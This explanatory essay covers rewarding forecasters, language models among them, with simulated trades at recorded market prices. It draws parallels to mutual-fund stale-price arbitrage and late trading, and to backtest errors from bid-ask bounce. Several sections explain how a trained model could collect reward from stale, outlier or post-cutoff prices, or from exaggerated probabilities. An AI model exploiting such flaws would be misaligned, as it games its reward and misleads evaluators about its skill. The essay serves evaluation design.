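# Rewarding forecasters with simulated trades at recorded market prices

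## How a simulated trade at a recorded price becomes a reward

A prediction market is an exchange where people buy and sell claims on future events, such as the winner of an election or next month's inflation figure. Its prices serve as forecasts, and anyone who disagrees with a price can bet against it. Researchers can score forecasters in a similar way without real money. They assume the forecaster traded at a price the market showed at some moment, wait for the outcome, and calculate the profit or loss. This simulated purchase or sale, with no order sent to any market, is called a paper trade. The saved price, or set of quotes, is called a price snapshot and stays fixed afterwards. Researchers use the resulting profit to rank forecasters and as a signal for training language models to forecast.

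One advantage of rewarding simulated trades is that a forecaster earns nothing by copying the market price. Many test questions for language models come from prediction markets, so a model can look up the crowd's probability and repeat it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that ambitious tests measure how far a system improves on the crowd. Trading profit measures this directly. But profit depends on the difference between the forecast and the recorded price, so an error in that price can produce a profit just as a good forecast can.

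### Contracts and order books

The basic contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys it for 40 cents gains 60 cents if the event happens and loses 40 cents if it doesn't, so they break even on average when the event's probability is 40%. This is why people read the price as a probability.

On the largest exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi, prices come from an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. The bid is the highest price at which a trader can sell, the ask is the lowest price at which a trader can buy, and the spread is the gap between them. The midpoint is the average of the bid and the ask, and there may be nobody willing to trade at it. Depth is the number of contracts on offer at each price. A trader who wants to buy at once takes the cheapest offers first, then more expensive ones. The fill is the part of the order that goes through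 and the price it gets. Market impact is how much the order itself worsens the price.

A market has several prices at any moment, and an archive can record one or all of them. Polymarket displays the midpoint between the bid and the ask, or the last trade price if the spread exceeds 10 cents. In the exchange's example, the bid is 34 cents and the ask is 40, so the displayed price is 37, but a buyer pays 40. The difference is largest for unlikely events. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach found that the median spread on Polymarket, in basis points, was more than three times as wide for contracts below 10 cents as for those between 40 and 60.

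### The reward

Let m be the recorded price in dollars, y the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and s the number of contracts. The reward for a paper trade is then

R = s(y − m).

A negative s represents a sale, which gains if the event does not happen. If the true probability is p, the average reward is s(p − m). The forecaster knows only its own estimate of p, and its edge is that estimate minus the price it would pay. If its estimate equals m, it has no edge and no reason to trade.

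Reinforcement learning uses such a number as a reward, making a program more likely to repeat the actions that scored higher. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) describes a common version for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes many answers to one question, and a grader gives each a reward. The training step then makes the model more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to give the rest. If one answer in 32 is right, the training step reinforces it strongly.

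Rewards based on outcomes are noisier in forecasting than in mathematics, because a good forecast can lose. The right probability of rolling a six is one in six, but when a six comes up, the highest reward goes to whoever said 100%. Because of this noise, Levy trained mainly on market prices instead of outcomes, giving a model more reward the closer it came to the market's probability. A model trained that way gets the highest reward for matching the market and can gain nothing by improving on it. With a simulated trade, the model can earn a reward only by disagreeing with the market, though that reward is still noisy.

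### What a fixed price takes out of the score

On a live exchange, traders can earn more by acting faster. *Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) points out that such markets tend to pay only the first person to bring in a piece of information. Gamblers even pay "courtsiders" to attend sports events and report what happens in real time, which the paper regards as little more than a waste for society. In a simulated trade, the recorded price m is fixed, so a forecaster that thinks for an hour gets the same price as one that answers in a second.

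Simulated trades also don't reward skill in placing orders, because every trade happens at the recorded price m. In a real market, a patient trader may post an offer to buy at 39 cents and wait for a seller, while an impatient one pays the ask.

A simulated trade also removes the forecaster's own effect on the price. In a live market, a large purchase pushes the price up. This usually hurts the buyer, but it can also let them profit without forecasting anything, either by selling to later buyers or by being scored on the holding's inflated value. Neither m nor y in the formula depends on the order, so moving the price earns nothing. However, the simulation assumes that the order would have had a negligible effect on the real price. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026), which trains trading programs on recorded orders, lists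 among its limitations that the recorded traders never react to the programs, and equates this with the same assumption.

A forecaster who holds real or simulated contracts on an open question gains by making the event happen, even if the price is frozen. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) treats this as a form of manipulation in its own right, and *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* argues for keeping contracts that create such incentives off the exchanges. Using only questions that have already resolved prevents the problem, since no action can then change the outcome, but a language model may have seen those outcomes in training.

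### Forecasting and execution in real trading

There is decent evidence that the skills a fixed price removes have a large effect on who makes money. Much of that evidence comes from Joshua Della Vedova's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets? Execution, not Information* (2026), whose abstract and main passages appear in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*. Della Vedova used 222 million Polymarket trades to split each trader's return into a directional part (whether the trader picked the winning side) and an execution part (the price the trader got). Retail traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million. Among human traders, the two parts shared less than 1% of their variance, so how often a trader was right barely predicted the prices they got.

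Someone who buys at 50 cents and is right 55% of the time makes 5 cents a contract on average, while someone who buys at 85 cents and is right 80% of the time loses 5 cents, despite being right more often. Bots entered more than eight days before the contract resolved, when prices had moved less toward the final result, while casual traders entered about three days before. Earlier entry accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage, and the rest came from earning the spread and placing orders better.

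*Prediction Versus Execution* (LeCompte) classifies an account as a bot if it makes more than 50 trades a day or more than 1,000 in total, so its bots will include some people who trade often. Picking the winning side is also a weak measure of forecasting, since anyone can do it often by buying heavy favourites. The study does show that raw trading profit mostly measures something other than forecasting skill, but it doesn't show that excellent forecasters lose money, because no group was more accurate than the prices implied. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from 588 million Polymarket trades, where about one in five losing traders had the direction right and lost mainly through poor execution.

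A paper trade removes the race and the order placement, but the formula still includes the entry price, m, so entering early still helps. Whoever picks the price snapshot now chooses the entry time instead of the trader. A test that saves prices a month before resolution leaves more room for profit than one that saves them the night before, whatever the forecasters are like.

The gap between accuracy and profit also appears when a machine does the forecasting. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to classify the next day's Bitcoin market as rising, flat or falling. The training reward for the class was 1 if correct and 0 if not. Accuracy rose, but the trained model earned a lower return in simulated trading than the untrained one. A correct call earned the same reward on a quiet day as on a day of violent movement, so the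 reward did not favor accuracy on the days when more money was at stake. The result comes from one small model and one asset, and Bitcoin is not an event contract. Still, the same problem could arise wherever the reward for a correct forecast ignores how much money the forecast would make.

The rule that turns a forecast into a trade can matter as much as the forecast. In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed one archive of Polymarket forecasts under several betting rules. Returns ranged from −55.5% to +15.9%, though the archive holds only 59 decisions.

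### Five hundred contracts at 40 cents

Leaving execution out of a score is therefore reasonable, but the score is flawed if the recorded price also leaves out costs that no trader could have avoided.

Suppose a contract last traded at 40 cents. The bid is 38 cents and the ask is 46. Sellers are offering 60 contracts at 46 cents, 200 at 55 and 240 at 63. A forecaster correctly puts the probability at 60%. If the archive holds only the last trade, a simulated purchase of 500 contracts is priced at 40 cents each, which gives an expected profit of 500 × (0.60 − 0.40) = $100.

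Buying the same 500 contracts from the order book gives an expected profit of $11.20, about a ninth of the figure at the recorded price. The first 60 contracts cost 46 cents each and are worth 60 cents, for a gain of $8.40. The next 200 gain 5 cents each, or $10.00. The last 240 cost 3 cents more than they are worth and lose $7.20. A sensible trader would stop after 260 contracts, with an expected profit of $18.40, because buying more at that moment would reduce it. Exchange fees would lower both profits.

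Of the missing $88.80, $30 comes from paying the ask instead of the last trade price on all 500 contracts. The other $58.80 comes from buying at higher asks after the lowest one runs out. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) calls this second cost the liquidity loss and gives expected profit as the number of contracts times the gap between true probability and price, minus that loss. The basic reward sets the liquidity loss to zero.

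The $100 rests on four assumptions:

1. The price is current. If traders have learned something since the last trade, 40 cents is a stale quote, a recorded price that no longer reflects what they know at the time of the simulated trade.
2. It is a price at which one could trade. Nobody in the example is selling at 40, or at the midpoint of 42. The worst failures are outlier quotes, recorded prices far from where trading took place, which come from an error, an empty book or one odd trade. A mistaken record of 5 cents would turn the same forecast into an expected $275.
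3. Any size is available. At the best ask there were 60 contracts, not 500.
4. The price and the forecaster's information date from the same moment. If the 60% rests on news that came out after the trade at 40 cents, the forecaster is being paid for reading the news.

Errors in the recorded prices don't average out, even if some are too high and others too low, because the forecaster chooses its side after seeing the price. Suppose two contracts are each worth 50 cents and anyone could trade them at 50, but the archive records one at 40 and the other at 60. A forecaster who says 50% for both buys the first and sells the second, and expects to make 10 cents a contract on each, even though its forecasts add no information to the real market prices. The more freedom it has to pick its trades, the more of them will be at the most inaccurate recorded prices, where the apparent edge is largest.

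### Why the size of the bet carries no information

The reward is linear in the number of contracts, s, so doubling s doubles the expected profit. If the forecaster's estimate is above the recorded price m, the best choice is the largest purchase the rules allow, and if it is below m, the largest sale. At a recorded price of 40 cents, the best trade is therefore the same for a forecaster who estimates 41% as for one who estimates 99%.

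With the real order book, the size of the trade depends on the forecaster's belief, because a higher-priced offer is worth taking only if the forecaster thinks the event is likely enough. The table uses the order book above with a limit of 500 contracts, and its expected profits assume the forecaster's belief is correct.

| Belief | Contracts bought at a recorded 40 cents | Expected profit | Contracts bought from the book | Expected profit |
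|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 500 | $5.00 | 0 | $0.00 |
| 50% | 500 | $50.00 | 60 | $2.40 |
| 60% | 500 | $100.00 | 260 | $18.40 |
| 70% | 500 | $150.00 | 500 | $61.20 |

Market impact, which a frozen price removes, makes a trader's order informative. The clearest example is an automated market maker, an older market design in which a formula sets the price and raises it with each purchase. Suppose the price starts at m, each contract bought raises it by k, and the trader's probability is p. Buying s contracts then costs sm + ks²/2, so the expected profit is s(p − m) − ks²/2, which is largest at s = (p − m)/k. That purchase raises the price to p, so the order reveals the trader's probability. With a frozen price, k = 0 and the best order has no upper limit.

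The standard tool in forecasting research for eliciting a probability is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The usual example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states r, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the outcome, which the forecaster can't reduce, and the second is zero only at r = p. With p at 60%, an honest report scores 0.24 on average and a report of 99% scores about 0.39.

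The paper trade with a fixed maximum bet is proper only in the weak sense. An honest report never has a lower expected reward than another report, but every report on the same side of the market price m has the same expected reward. Gu and colleagues give an example in which profit is a misleading measure of accuracy. The market price implies 50%, the true probability is 60% and the forecaster reports 90%. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market and has a worse Brier score, yet it earns an average of 10 cents on every contract it buys. Making the bet proportional to the gap between the reported probability and the price does not help by itself, because the expected reward then rises with the reported probability up to 100%, which rewards exaggeration. Other rules for sizing bets range from better to worse than this one.

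GRPO can also teach the model to trade in the wrong direction. In the form that Levy gives, the training step subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers concern one contract, differ only in s, and receive only R, every reward contains the same factor (y − m). The division cancels the size of this factor and leaves only its sign. Training then encourages larger purchases if the event happened and discourages them equally if it did not. On average, that favours buying when p exceeds one half, whatever the price. A contract at 10 cents with a true probability of 20% is worth buying, but this training step would teach the model to sell it. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem, because the average incentive to buy is then proportional to p − m.

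### Three clocks

The fourth assumption, that the price and the forecaster's information date from the same moment, needs closer attention than the others because even a perfectly accurate price can violate it. Three times matter: when the price was saved, when the relevant news broke, and the information cutoff, the latest moment from which the forecaster has information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an admissible forecast as one that uses only information available strictly before the time of decision. A simulated trade must also use the price from the time of decision.

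For example, a contract on whether a court will block a merger might trade at 40 cents at noon, two hours before the court publishes a ruling that all but settles the matter. If the recorded price and the forecaster's information cutoff are both from noon, a profit reflects foresight about the ruling. If both are from 6 p.m., the forecaster and the traders have all seen the ruling, so a profit has to come from interpreting it better than the traders did.

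If the forecaster's information stops at noon but the price was recorded at six that evening, the forecaster is at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than it seems. By evening the price is about 98 cents, which is about right, and a trade at a fair price breaks even on average, however little the trader knows. The mismatch therefore hides skill, because even a noon forecast far better than the market's 40 cents would earn roughly zero.

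The opposite mismatch, in which the price is older than the forecaster's information, makes the forecaster appear skilled. With a price from noon and a cutoff of six, the forecaster can read the ruling instead of predicting it, give a probability of 98%, and buy 500 contracts at 40 cents for an expected profit of $290. Even a short gap can produce this profit if the news comes out during it. The records can hide the gap, since a file saved at noon may contain a last trade from nine in the morning. The price's timestamp therefore has to show when the price arose, not when the file was saved. The cutoff can also be wrong, as when Paleka and colleagues found a web page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

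## Mutual funds that sold at out-of-date prices

For decades, investors in US mutual funds could buy with real money at a recorded price that their own order could not move, as forecasters do in simulated trades. A mutual fund pools investors' money in a portfolio of stocks or bonds. Most US mutual funds are open-end funds, which sell new shares directly to investors and buy back shares from anyone who wants to leave. There is no order book and often no fee, so orders for $1,000 and $1 million get the same price.

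That price is the net asset value (NAV), the market value of everything the fund holds divided by the number of fund shares. A fund with $100 million of holdings and 10 million shares has a NAV of $10. Most funds calculate it once a day, when the New York stock market closes at 4 p.m., and they traditionally valued each holding at the price of its last trade. In the reward formula R = s(y − m), m is replaced by the NAV an investor pays and y by the NAV at which the investor later redeems.

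### Friday's price on Monday afternoon

Until January 1969 most funds used backward pricing, selling shares at a NAV calculated before the order arrived. Freedman (1968), an official of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, described the timetable in *Projections, Forward Pricing, and Group Purchasing*. Funds calculated one price at 1:00 p.m. and another at 3:30 p.m., and the 3:30 price applied from 4:30 that afternoon until 2:00 p.m. on the next trading day. At 1:45 on a Tuesday, a buyer could see how far the market had risen since Monday afternoon and still pay Monday's price. At least one fund offered to tell dealers the next price before it took effect, so they could pick the lower of two known prices.

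On the evening of Sunday, March 31, 1968, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the US would cut back its bombing of North Vietnam and that he would not run for re-election. Stocks jumped the next morning. Freedman describes someone who bought $1 million of shares in a fund with no sales charge at Friday's 3:30 price, then redeemed them at about 4 p.m. on Monday at that day's 3:30 price.

The SEC's staff already wanted to end backward pricing. Cohen (2023), who drafted the rule as a member of that staff, recalls in *SEC Adoption of Forward Pricing Rule 22c-1* that two industry bodies had opposed it. They conceded that backward pricing cost existing shareholders money but called the amount insignificant. After Johnson's speech, speculative money poured into the funds and out again within days. Fund executives complained to the SEC about the disruption, and the opposition faded.

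Rule 22c-1 took effect on January 13, 1969. It requires forward pricing, which means an order gets the first net asset value (NAV) calculated after the order comes in. In its 1968 adopting release, the SEC also told funds to time-stamp orders on receipt, since nobody can check whether a fund followed the rule without knowing when each order arrived.

Under forward pricing, investors placed their orders before the fund calculated the price they would get. But the fund could still base that price on trades made many hours before the order.

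### Tokyo's closing prices at the New York close

The problem was most serious in American funds that held foreign stocks. A trader could exploit a fund of Japanese stocks as follows:

1. The Tokyo market closes at least 13 hours before 4 p.m. in New York. Its closing prices reflect what traders knew then.
2. The US market rises sharply during the New York day. Foreign markets tend to follow the US market, so Japanese stocks will probably rise when Tokyo reopens.
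3. At 3:55 p.m. the trader orders fund shares. The order is on time and gets the 4 p.m. NAV, as the forward-pricing rule requires.
4. The fund calculates that NAV from Tokyo's old closing prices, so it leaves out the expected rise.
5. Tokyo reopens higher, and the next day's NAV includes the gain. The trader redeems then, or waits for a sharp fall in the US market and sells at a price that is too high.

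European stocks offered the same opportunity, with a shorter delay, because most European markets closed by 11:30 a.m. New York time. Ciccotello, Edelen and colleagues (2002) observe in *Trading at Stale Prices with Modern Technology* that stale prices in effect restored backward pricing. Investors did place their orders before the NAV was calculated, but by then they could know news that had come out after the trades on which the NAV was based. This is the clock problem from the end of the previous section, since a price stamped 4 p.m. could come from trades made the night before.

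Zitzewitz (2003) estimated in *How Widespread is Late Trading in Mutual Funds?* that a 1% rise in S&P 500 futures between 11:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. predicted a rise of about 0.35% in an international fund's price the next day. A 3% afternoon rise therefore predicted a gain of about 1%.

Suppose the fund with $100 million of holdings and 10 million shares is in that position. The trader buys $1 million of shares at the $10 NAV and gets 100,000. Overnight the holdings rise 1%, to $101 million, but the trader's money stays in cash because Tokyo was closed when it arrived. The fund now has $102 million and 10.1 million shares, so the NAV is about $10.099 and the trader has made $9,901. Without the trader, the NAV would have been $10.10, so the other shareholders have lost about a tenth of a cent on each of their 10 million shares, or the same $9,901 in total. This loss is called dilution. If the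 trader had paid $10.10, a price that includes the expected rise, neither the trader nor the other shareholders would have gained or lost anything from the trade.

Stocks that trade in New York can have stale prices too. If a small company's stock last trades at 2 p.m., its closing price doesn't reflect a market rise over the next two hours. Chalmers, Edelen and Kadlec (2000), in *Predictable Changes in NAV*, point out that economists had known about this pattern for decades but mostly regarded it as an illusion in the data, because anyone who tried to buy the stock at its 2 p.m. price would find that sellers now wanted more. Mutual funds let investors profit from the pattern by selling shares of their portfolios at those stale prices. A simulated trade at a recorded last-trade price likewise lets a forecaster earn a reward from a price that was no longer available.

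### What the strategy earned

Chalmers and colleagues studied 918 US funds from February 1998 to March 2000. Their trader checked S&P 500 futures at 3:55 p.m. and traded only when the day's move was in the top or bottom 2.5% of moves over the preceding 30 months. They kept to about 12 trades a year because many funds limited how often investors could switch. Foreign stock funds gained more than 0.8% per trade the next day. US stock funds gained an average of 0.23% after subtracting the market's own move, but those that held small companies and reacted strongly to the market averaged 0.84%.

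The day's US return explained only about 11% of the variation in the foreign funds' next-day returns, so many individual trades lost money. Over a year, the strategy earned about 15% in foreign funds beyond what its exposure to US stock indices accounted for. That figure probably overstates the gain from the strategy, since holding the same funds earned 9.9% by the same measure, though that estimate was too noisy to distinguish from zero. A safer estimate is about 10%, the gain per trade multiplied by 12 trades.

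Other researchers found the same opportunity. In *Day Trading International Mutual Funds* (2001), Goetzmann, Ivković and Rouwenhorst applied a simple day-trading rule to 391 international funds and reported large profits. In *Who Cares About Shareholders?* (2003), Zitzewitz estimated available returns of 35–70% a year in international funds and 10–25% in funds holding small-company stocks, high-yield bonds or convertible bonds. His figures are much higher than those of Chalmers and colleagues, largely because his strategy trades more often. It switches between fund and cash whenever the expected next-day return changes sign, which a fund that enforced its trading limits would not have allowed.

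All these returns come from simulations on past data, but the usual objections to such simulations are weaker here because the funds really did sell at the recorded price and accepted large orders. The main obstacles were fees and trading limits. Sales charges often applied only when investors first entered a family of funds, after which they could switch between its funds for free. Customer-service staff told Chalmers and colleagues that funds seldom enforced the limits on trades below $1 million.

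### Who paid for the gains

The profits came from the other shareholders. Ciccotello and colleagues report an estimate that traders took about $420 million from long-term holders over 26 months in about a fifth of the international funds open to US investors. If these funds were typical, the total exceeded $1 billion, and the average international fund lost nearly 0.5% a year. Zitzewitz estimates that the annual loss in international funds rose from 0.56% in 1998–99 to 1.14% in 2001. Hedgeweek's *Deterring fund arbitrage* cites an academic estimate of up to $5 billion a year. The dollar totals depend on the year and on how the researchers scale up from their samples, so the percentages are better evidence.

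Unlike in a mutual fund, nobody loses money when a forecaster exploits an old price in a simulated trade. One consequence is that the forecaster's gain has no natural limit. In the fund example, the holdings gain $1 million overnight, and all the shareholders divide that gain. A trader who buys s shares of a fund with N existing shares gets the fraction s/(N + s) of it, which is $500,000 for 10 million shares and about $909,000 for 100 million. No order can earn more than $1 million. A simulated trade at $10 with a payoff of $10.10 would pay $1 million for 10 million shares and $10 million for 100 million.

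Exploitation of out-of-date prices may also be harder to detect when the trades are simulated. Fund shareholders had a reason to complain, regulators had a duty to protect them, and economists could look for the missing money. With a simulated reward, the harm falls on whoever relies on the score, who may see only a forecaster that appears good.

Stale prices also distorted fund managers' scores. Qian's *Stale Prices and the Performance Evaluation of Mutual Funds* shows that they add a spurious component to alpha, the standard measure of a manager's skill. Dilution caused by traders who exploit stale prices shifts measured performance in the opposite direction. A manager's score could therefore be wrong even if the manager never tried to exploit those prices.

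### Canary Capital and orders after the close

On September 3, 2003, New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, filed a complaint against Canary Capital Partners, a hedge fund firm run by Edward Stern. Canary traded mutual funds in two ways that had very different legal status.

Much of Canary's business was market timing, the industry's name for rapid trading in and out of funds, often to exploit stale prices. Orders arrived before 4 p.m. and got the 4 p.m. price. This was legal in itself, although many funds said in their prospectuses that they discouraged it. According to Quimbee's *State of New York v. Canary Capital Partners, LLC*, dozens of fund families agreed to let Canary trade this way, and the funds never told their other investors.

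Canary also engaged in late trading, which is illegal. A late trader orders after 4 p.m. and still gets that day's 4 p.m. price, although the forward-pricing rule requires the next day's. If a large company announces unexpectedly good profits at 5 p.m. and futures rise, the late trader can buy at a price from before the announcement. CBS News reported that Spitzer compared late trading to betting on a horse race after the finish. The complaint described orders as late as 9 p.m., some through Bank of America.

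Canary returned 49.5% after fees in 2000 and had $184 million by early 2001, according to ThinkAdvisor (2003). *Hedge Fund to Pay $40 Million Settlement in Alleged Illegal Trading Scheme* reported that Canary settled for $30 million in restitution and a $10 million penalty without admitting wrongdoing. Stern agreed to stay out of mutual fund trading for ten years.

Zitzewitz looked for late trading in the funds' daily cash flows. If every order came in before 4 p.m., the money entering a fund should be unrelated to market moves that evening. In data from 1998 to 2003, inflows were related to market moves between 4:15 and 9 p.m., but not to moves after 9 p.m. The first version of the study found late trading in one in six fund families. *Mutual fund industry disputes trading study* reported that an industry lobby group disputed the method. A later version of the study found statistically significant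 signs of late trading in 39 of 66 families. The evidence for Zitzewitz's reading is fairly strong, because the relation was about three times as large in families that regulators had cited for late trading, and it faded once the investigations began. Some of those families may not have known about the late trading, because brokers could add orders after 4 p.m. before passing on the day's total.

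Zitzewitz also calculated what a trader could have earned from each practice. The table gives annual returns above those from holding the same average amount of the same funds.

| Funds | Stale prices only | Late trading only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| International stocks | 37.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| US stocks | 3.2% | 10.7% | 13.6% |
| US technology stocks | 2.4% | 18.7% | 20.9% |

In international funds, the legal strategy earned nearly all of the available return, and late trading added about three percentage points. Late trading mattered more in US funds, where the 4 p.m. price was mostly current and a trader needed evening news to beat it. Late trading cost shareholders of international funds an average of 0.038% a year and those of US funds 0.009%. Together, these losses would be about $400 million a year if the rest of the industry was similar. Late trading caused the scandal, but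 it cost shareholders much less than the strategy that complied with the forward-pricing rule. Even in 2001, a bad year, late trading took only about 0.08% from international funds, while dilution from stale prices was 1.14%.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

Fair-value pricing corrects the stale price itself by replacing a holding's last trade price with an estimate of its value at 4 p.m. Ciccotello and colleagues say the estimate must make it impossible to predict the next change in NAV from information that is public at 4 p.m. The estimate can be wrong about individual stocks, as long as traders can't tell in which direction.

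Chalmers and colleagues tested a simple price adjustment on a fund of small US companies, whose daily price they rebuilt from its holdings. They adjusted each stock's last trade price for the move in index futures since that trade, scaled by how strongly the fund reacts to the market. This cut the average gain per trade from 0.45% to 0.20%. Using the midpoint of the closing bid and ask instead left the gain at 0.44%, which surprised them, since dealers can update their quotes when nobody trades. The futures adjustment averaged less than 5 cents a share, which is small compared with a typical bid-ask spread. Errors of that size are easy to overlook in a single stock, but after a market rise they all make the prices too low, so a trader who buys the whole portfolio profits from all of them.

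Fair-value pricing was weak because it depended on the fund's judgment. On October 28, 1997, the Hong Kong market fell about 14%, and New York rallied later that day. Fidelity, a large fund company, estimated new values for its Hong Kong stocks, while some other companies used the closing prices. Investors who had bought in the hope of an easy profit complained to the SEC about the estimates. In 2001 the SEC told funds that they had to use fair values if a significant event occurred between the foreign close and the NAV calculation, yet Zitzewitz found that the vast majority still weren't updating their prices for market moves. Funds with high expenses and more insiders on their boards tended to be the slowest to protect shareholders. Zitzewitz suspected that some managers wanted to keep the opportunity available for chosen clients, and the investigations later found such deals.

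A redemption fee charges traders for using a wrong price but doesn't correct it. About a quarter of the foreign stock funds without sales charges in Chalmers and colleagues' sample charged a transaction fee, which averaged 1.8%. That is more than twice the average gain per trade, so a fee of this size would stop most of the trading if funds applied it to everyone. Trading would still be profitable on days when the price was wrong by more than the fee, and an ordinary investor who needs cash pays the same charge as a speculator. Funds also made exceptions, and Quimbee notes that some managers waived their early-redemption fees for Canary. Goetzmann and colleagues preferred correcting the price, partly because a fund with fair prices has less need to police its customers. Limits on trading frequency have similar weaknesses. Imtiaz Mazumder, Miller and Naka (2008), in *Trading strategies of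 the US‐based international mutual funds*, found strategies that stayed profitable under various limits and minimum holding periods, and even under a rule the SEC had proposed.

Enforcing the 4 p.m. cutoff stops late trading but doesn't fix stale prices. Under a hard close, the strict version of the cutoff, the fund or its record-keeper must receive the order itself by 4 p.m., so a broker can't add to the list in the evening. The SEC proposed a hard close again in *Open-End Fund Liquidity Risk Management Programs and Swing Pricing* (2022). With perfect enforcement, the international trader in the table would still earn 37.1%, down from 40.3%.

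That 2022 proposal also included swing pricing to deal with the cost of the fund's own trades. When many investors leave at once, the fund has to sell holdings. *Swing pricing and fragility in open-end mutual funds*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes how traditional pricing leaves the remaining investors to bear the spread and the price drop from those sales. Under swing pricing, the fund lowers the NAV on days of heavy net selling and raises it on days of heavy net buying, so the investors trading that day pay more of the cost. The amount swing pricing could recover is disputed. The ICI, the US fund industry's association, estimated average dilution in US bond funds at only 0.01–0.05% a day in March 2020, a month of severe market stress.

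Swing pricing restores a rough form of market impact, because the price depends on the orders. It would charge stale-price traders if enough of them traded on the same day. But the fund bases the adjustment on its trading costs, which have no fixed relation to how far Tokyo stocks are about to rise. A single trader on a quiet day would also still buy at the old price.

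## Stock and option studies that profited from recording errors

Mutual funds traded at their out-of-date prices, but nobody on a stock exchange has to trade again at the last recorded price. Researchers who backtest a trading strategy (test it on past data) often assume they could have traded at that price. Several well-known findings in finance shrank by half or almost disappeared once someone checked which prices a trader could have got.

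### Bid-ask bounce

Suppose a stock stays worth $5.00 for weeks, with a constant bid of $4.90 and ask of $5.10. It closes at $5.10 if the day's last trader bought at the ask, and at $4.90 if they sold at the bid. The closing price therefore jumps between the two, a pattern known as bid-ask bounce.

A trading rule might buy any stock whose price has just fallen. If the stock closes at $5.10 on Monday and $4.90 on Tuesday, an apparent fall of 3.9%, the rule buys on paper at $4.90. The next close is equally likely to be $4.90 or $5.10, so the average gain is 10 cents, or 2% in a day. A real trader who wanted to trade immediately would buy at $5.10, sell at $4.90 and lose 20 cents.

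Studies of corporate bonds have reported large profits from buying recent losers and from buying recent winners. *Common pitfalls in the evaluation of corporate bond strategies* (Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti, 2024) argues that these profits came mainly from noise in transaction prices and from ad hoc trimming of extreme returns.

Bounce also inflates the returns of a strategy that ignores recent prices, if it puts the same amount of money into each stock. Say two stocks like the one above close at $4.90 and $5.10. Investing $1,000 in each buys 204.08 shares of the first and 196.08 of the second. At the next close the shares are worth $5.00 each on average, or $2,000.80 in total. The 80-cent gain comes from buying more of the stock whose recorded price was too low.

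That is only 0.04% a day, but it adds up to about 10% a year for a strategy that resets its holdings to equal amounts every evening. The daily bias is roughly the square of half the spread, measured as a fraction of the price. A $50 stock with the same 20-cent spread would gain only about 0.1% a year, so the problem mostly affects low-priced stocks with wide spreads. The bias can be larger for options. *Very Noisy Option Prices and Inferences Regarding Option Returns* (Duarte, Jones and Wang, 2019) found biases in estimated returns that in some cases exceeded 0.5% a day. By the same arithmetic, half a spread equal to 7% of the price is enough to produce a bias of about that size.

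Event contracts priced at a few cents are even more exposed to such errors. A contract worth 5 cents might have a bid of 4 and an ask of 6. A simulated bet of $100 at the last trade price buys 2,500 contracts if that price was 4 cents and 1,667 if it was 6. At 5 cents each, those contracts are worth $125.00 and $83.33, so a bettor with no opinion about the event makes an average profit of 4.2%. If every bet is for the same number of contracts, the two errors cancel, as long as the bettor doesn't choose its trades by price.

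### The return on small companies

In 1981 researchers reported that shares in small companies had earned more than the standard theory of risk and return could explain, a finding that became known as the size effect. Many of the estimates averaged daily returns across stocks, which is equivalent to resetting every holding to an equal value at each day's closing prices.

Blume and Stambaugh (1983), in *Biases in Computed Returns*, recalculated the size effect for buy-and-hold portfolios, which benefit from the pricing error once, at purchase, rather than every day. Over the full year, the effect was half as large as earlier studies had reported, and on average all of it came from January. Roll (1983), in *On computing mean returns and the small firm premium*, also found that buying and holding halved the small-company premium. Roll expected similar biases whenever researchers sort stocks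 by anything related to trading volume.

Blume and Stambaugh's only direct data on spreads were one day's closing bids and asks for 332 low-priced stocks. The halving comes from calculating returns in two ways, so it doesn't depend on those quotes. But any other short-lived price swing would also shrink the measured effect, so bounce may not account for all of the halving.

Some of the January return may come from the closing prices too. *Trading Patterns, Bid-Ask Spreads and Estimated Security Returns* found that closing prices tend to be at the bid in December and at the ask in early January. The stock in the example would then show a gain of 4.1% over the new year with no change in either quote. Buying and holding doesn't remove this error, because it is systematic. The paper found large effects on the two trading days around the end of the year, especially for low-priced stocks, so the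 error can't explain a gain spread over the whole month.

A recording error in the benchmark can also make a good strategy look bad. Canina, Michaely and colleagues (1998), in *Caveat Compounder*, examined a widely used index that gives every stock equal weight. Its compounded daily returns differed from its monthly returns by 0.43% a month, or about 6% a year. They note that this difference is large enough to reverse a study's conclusions.

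### Options on Internet stocks

Options seemed to provide a much cleaner test because they give a second price for the same stock. A call option is the right to buy a stock at a fixed price, called the exercise price, and a put option is the right to sell it at a fixed price. Someone who buys a call and sells a put with the same exercise price and expiry date ends up buying the stock at that price whether it rises or falls. The two options, plus enough cash to pay the exercise price, form a synthetic share, which should cost about the same as a real share after small corrections for dividends and early exercise. This relation is called put-call parity.

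If the synthetic share is cheaper, a trader can buy it, sell the real share and keep the difference. A trader who doesn't own the share has to borrow one to sell, which is called short selling. A lasting gap in this direction therefore suggests that the stock is hard to sell short.

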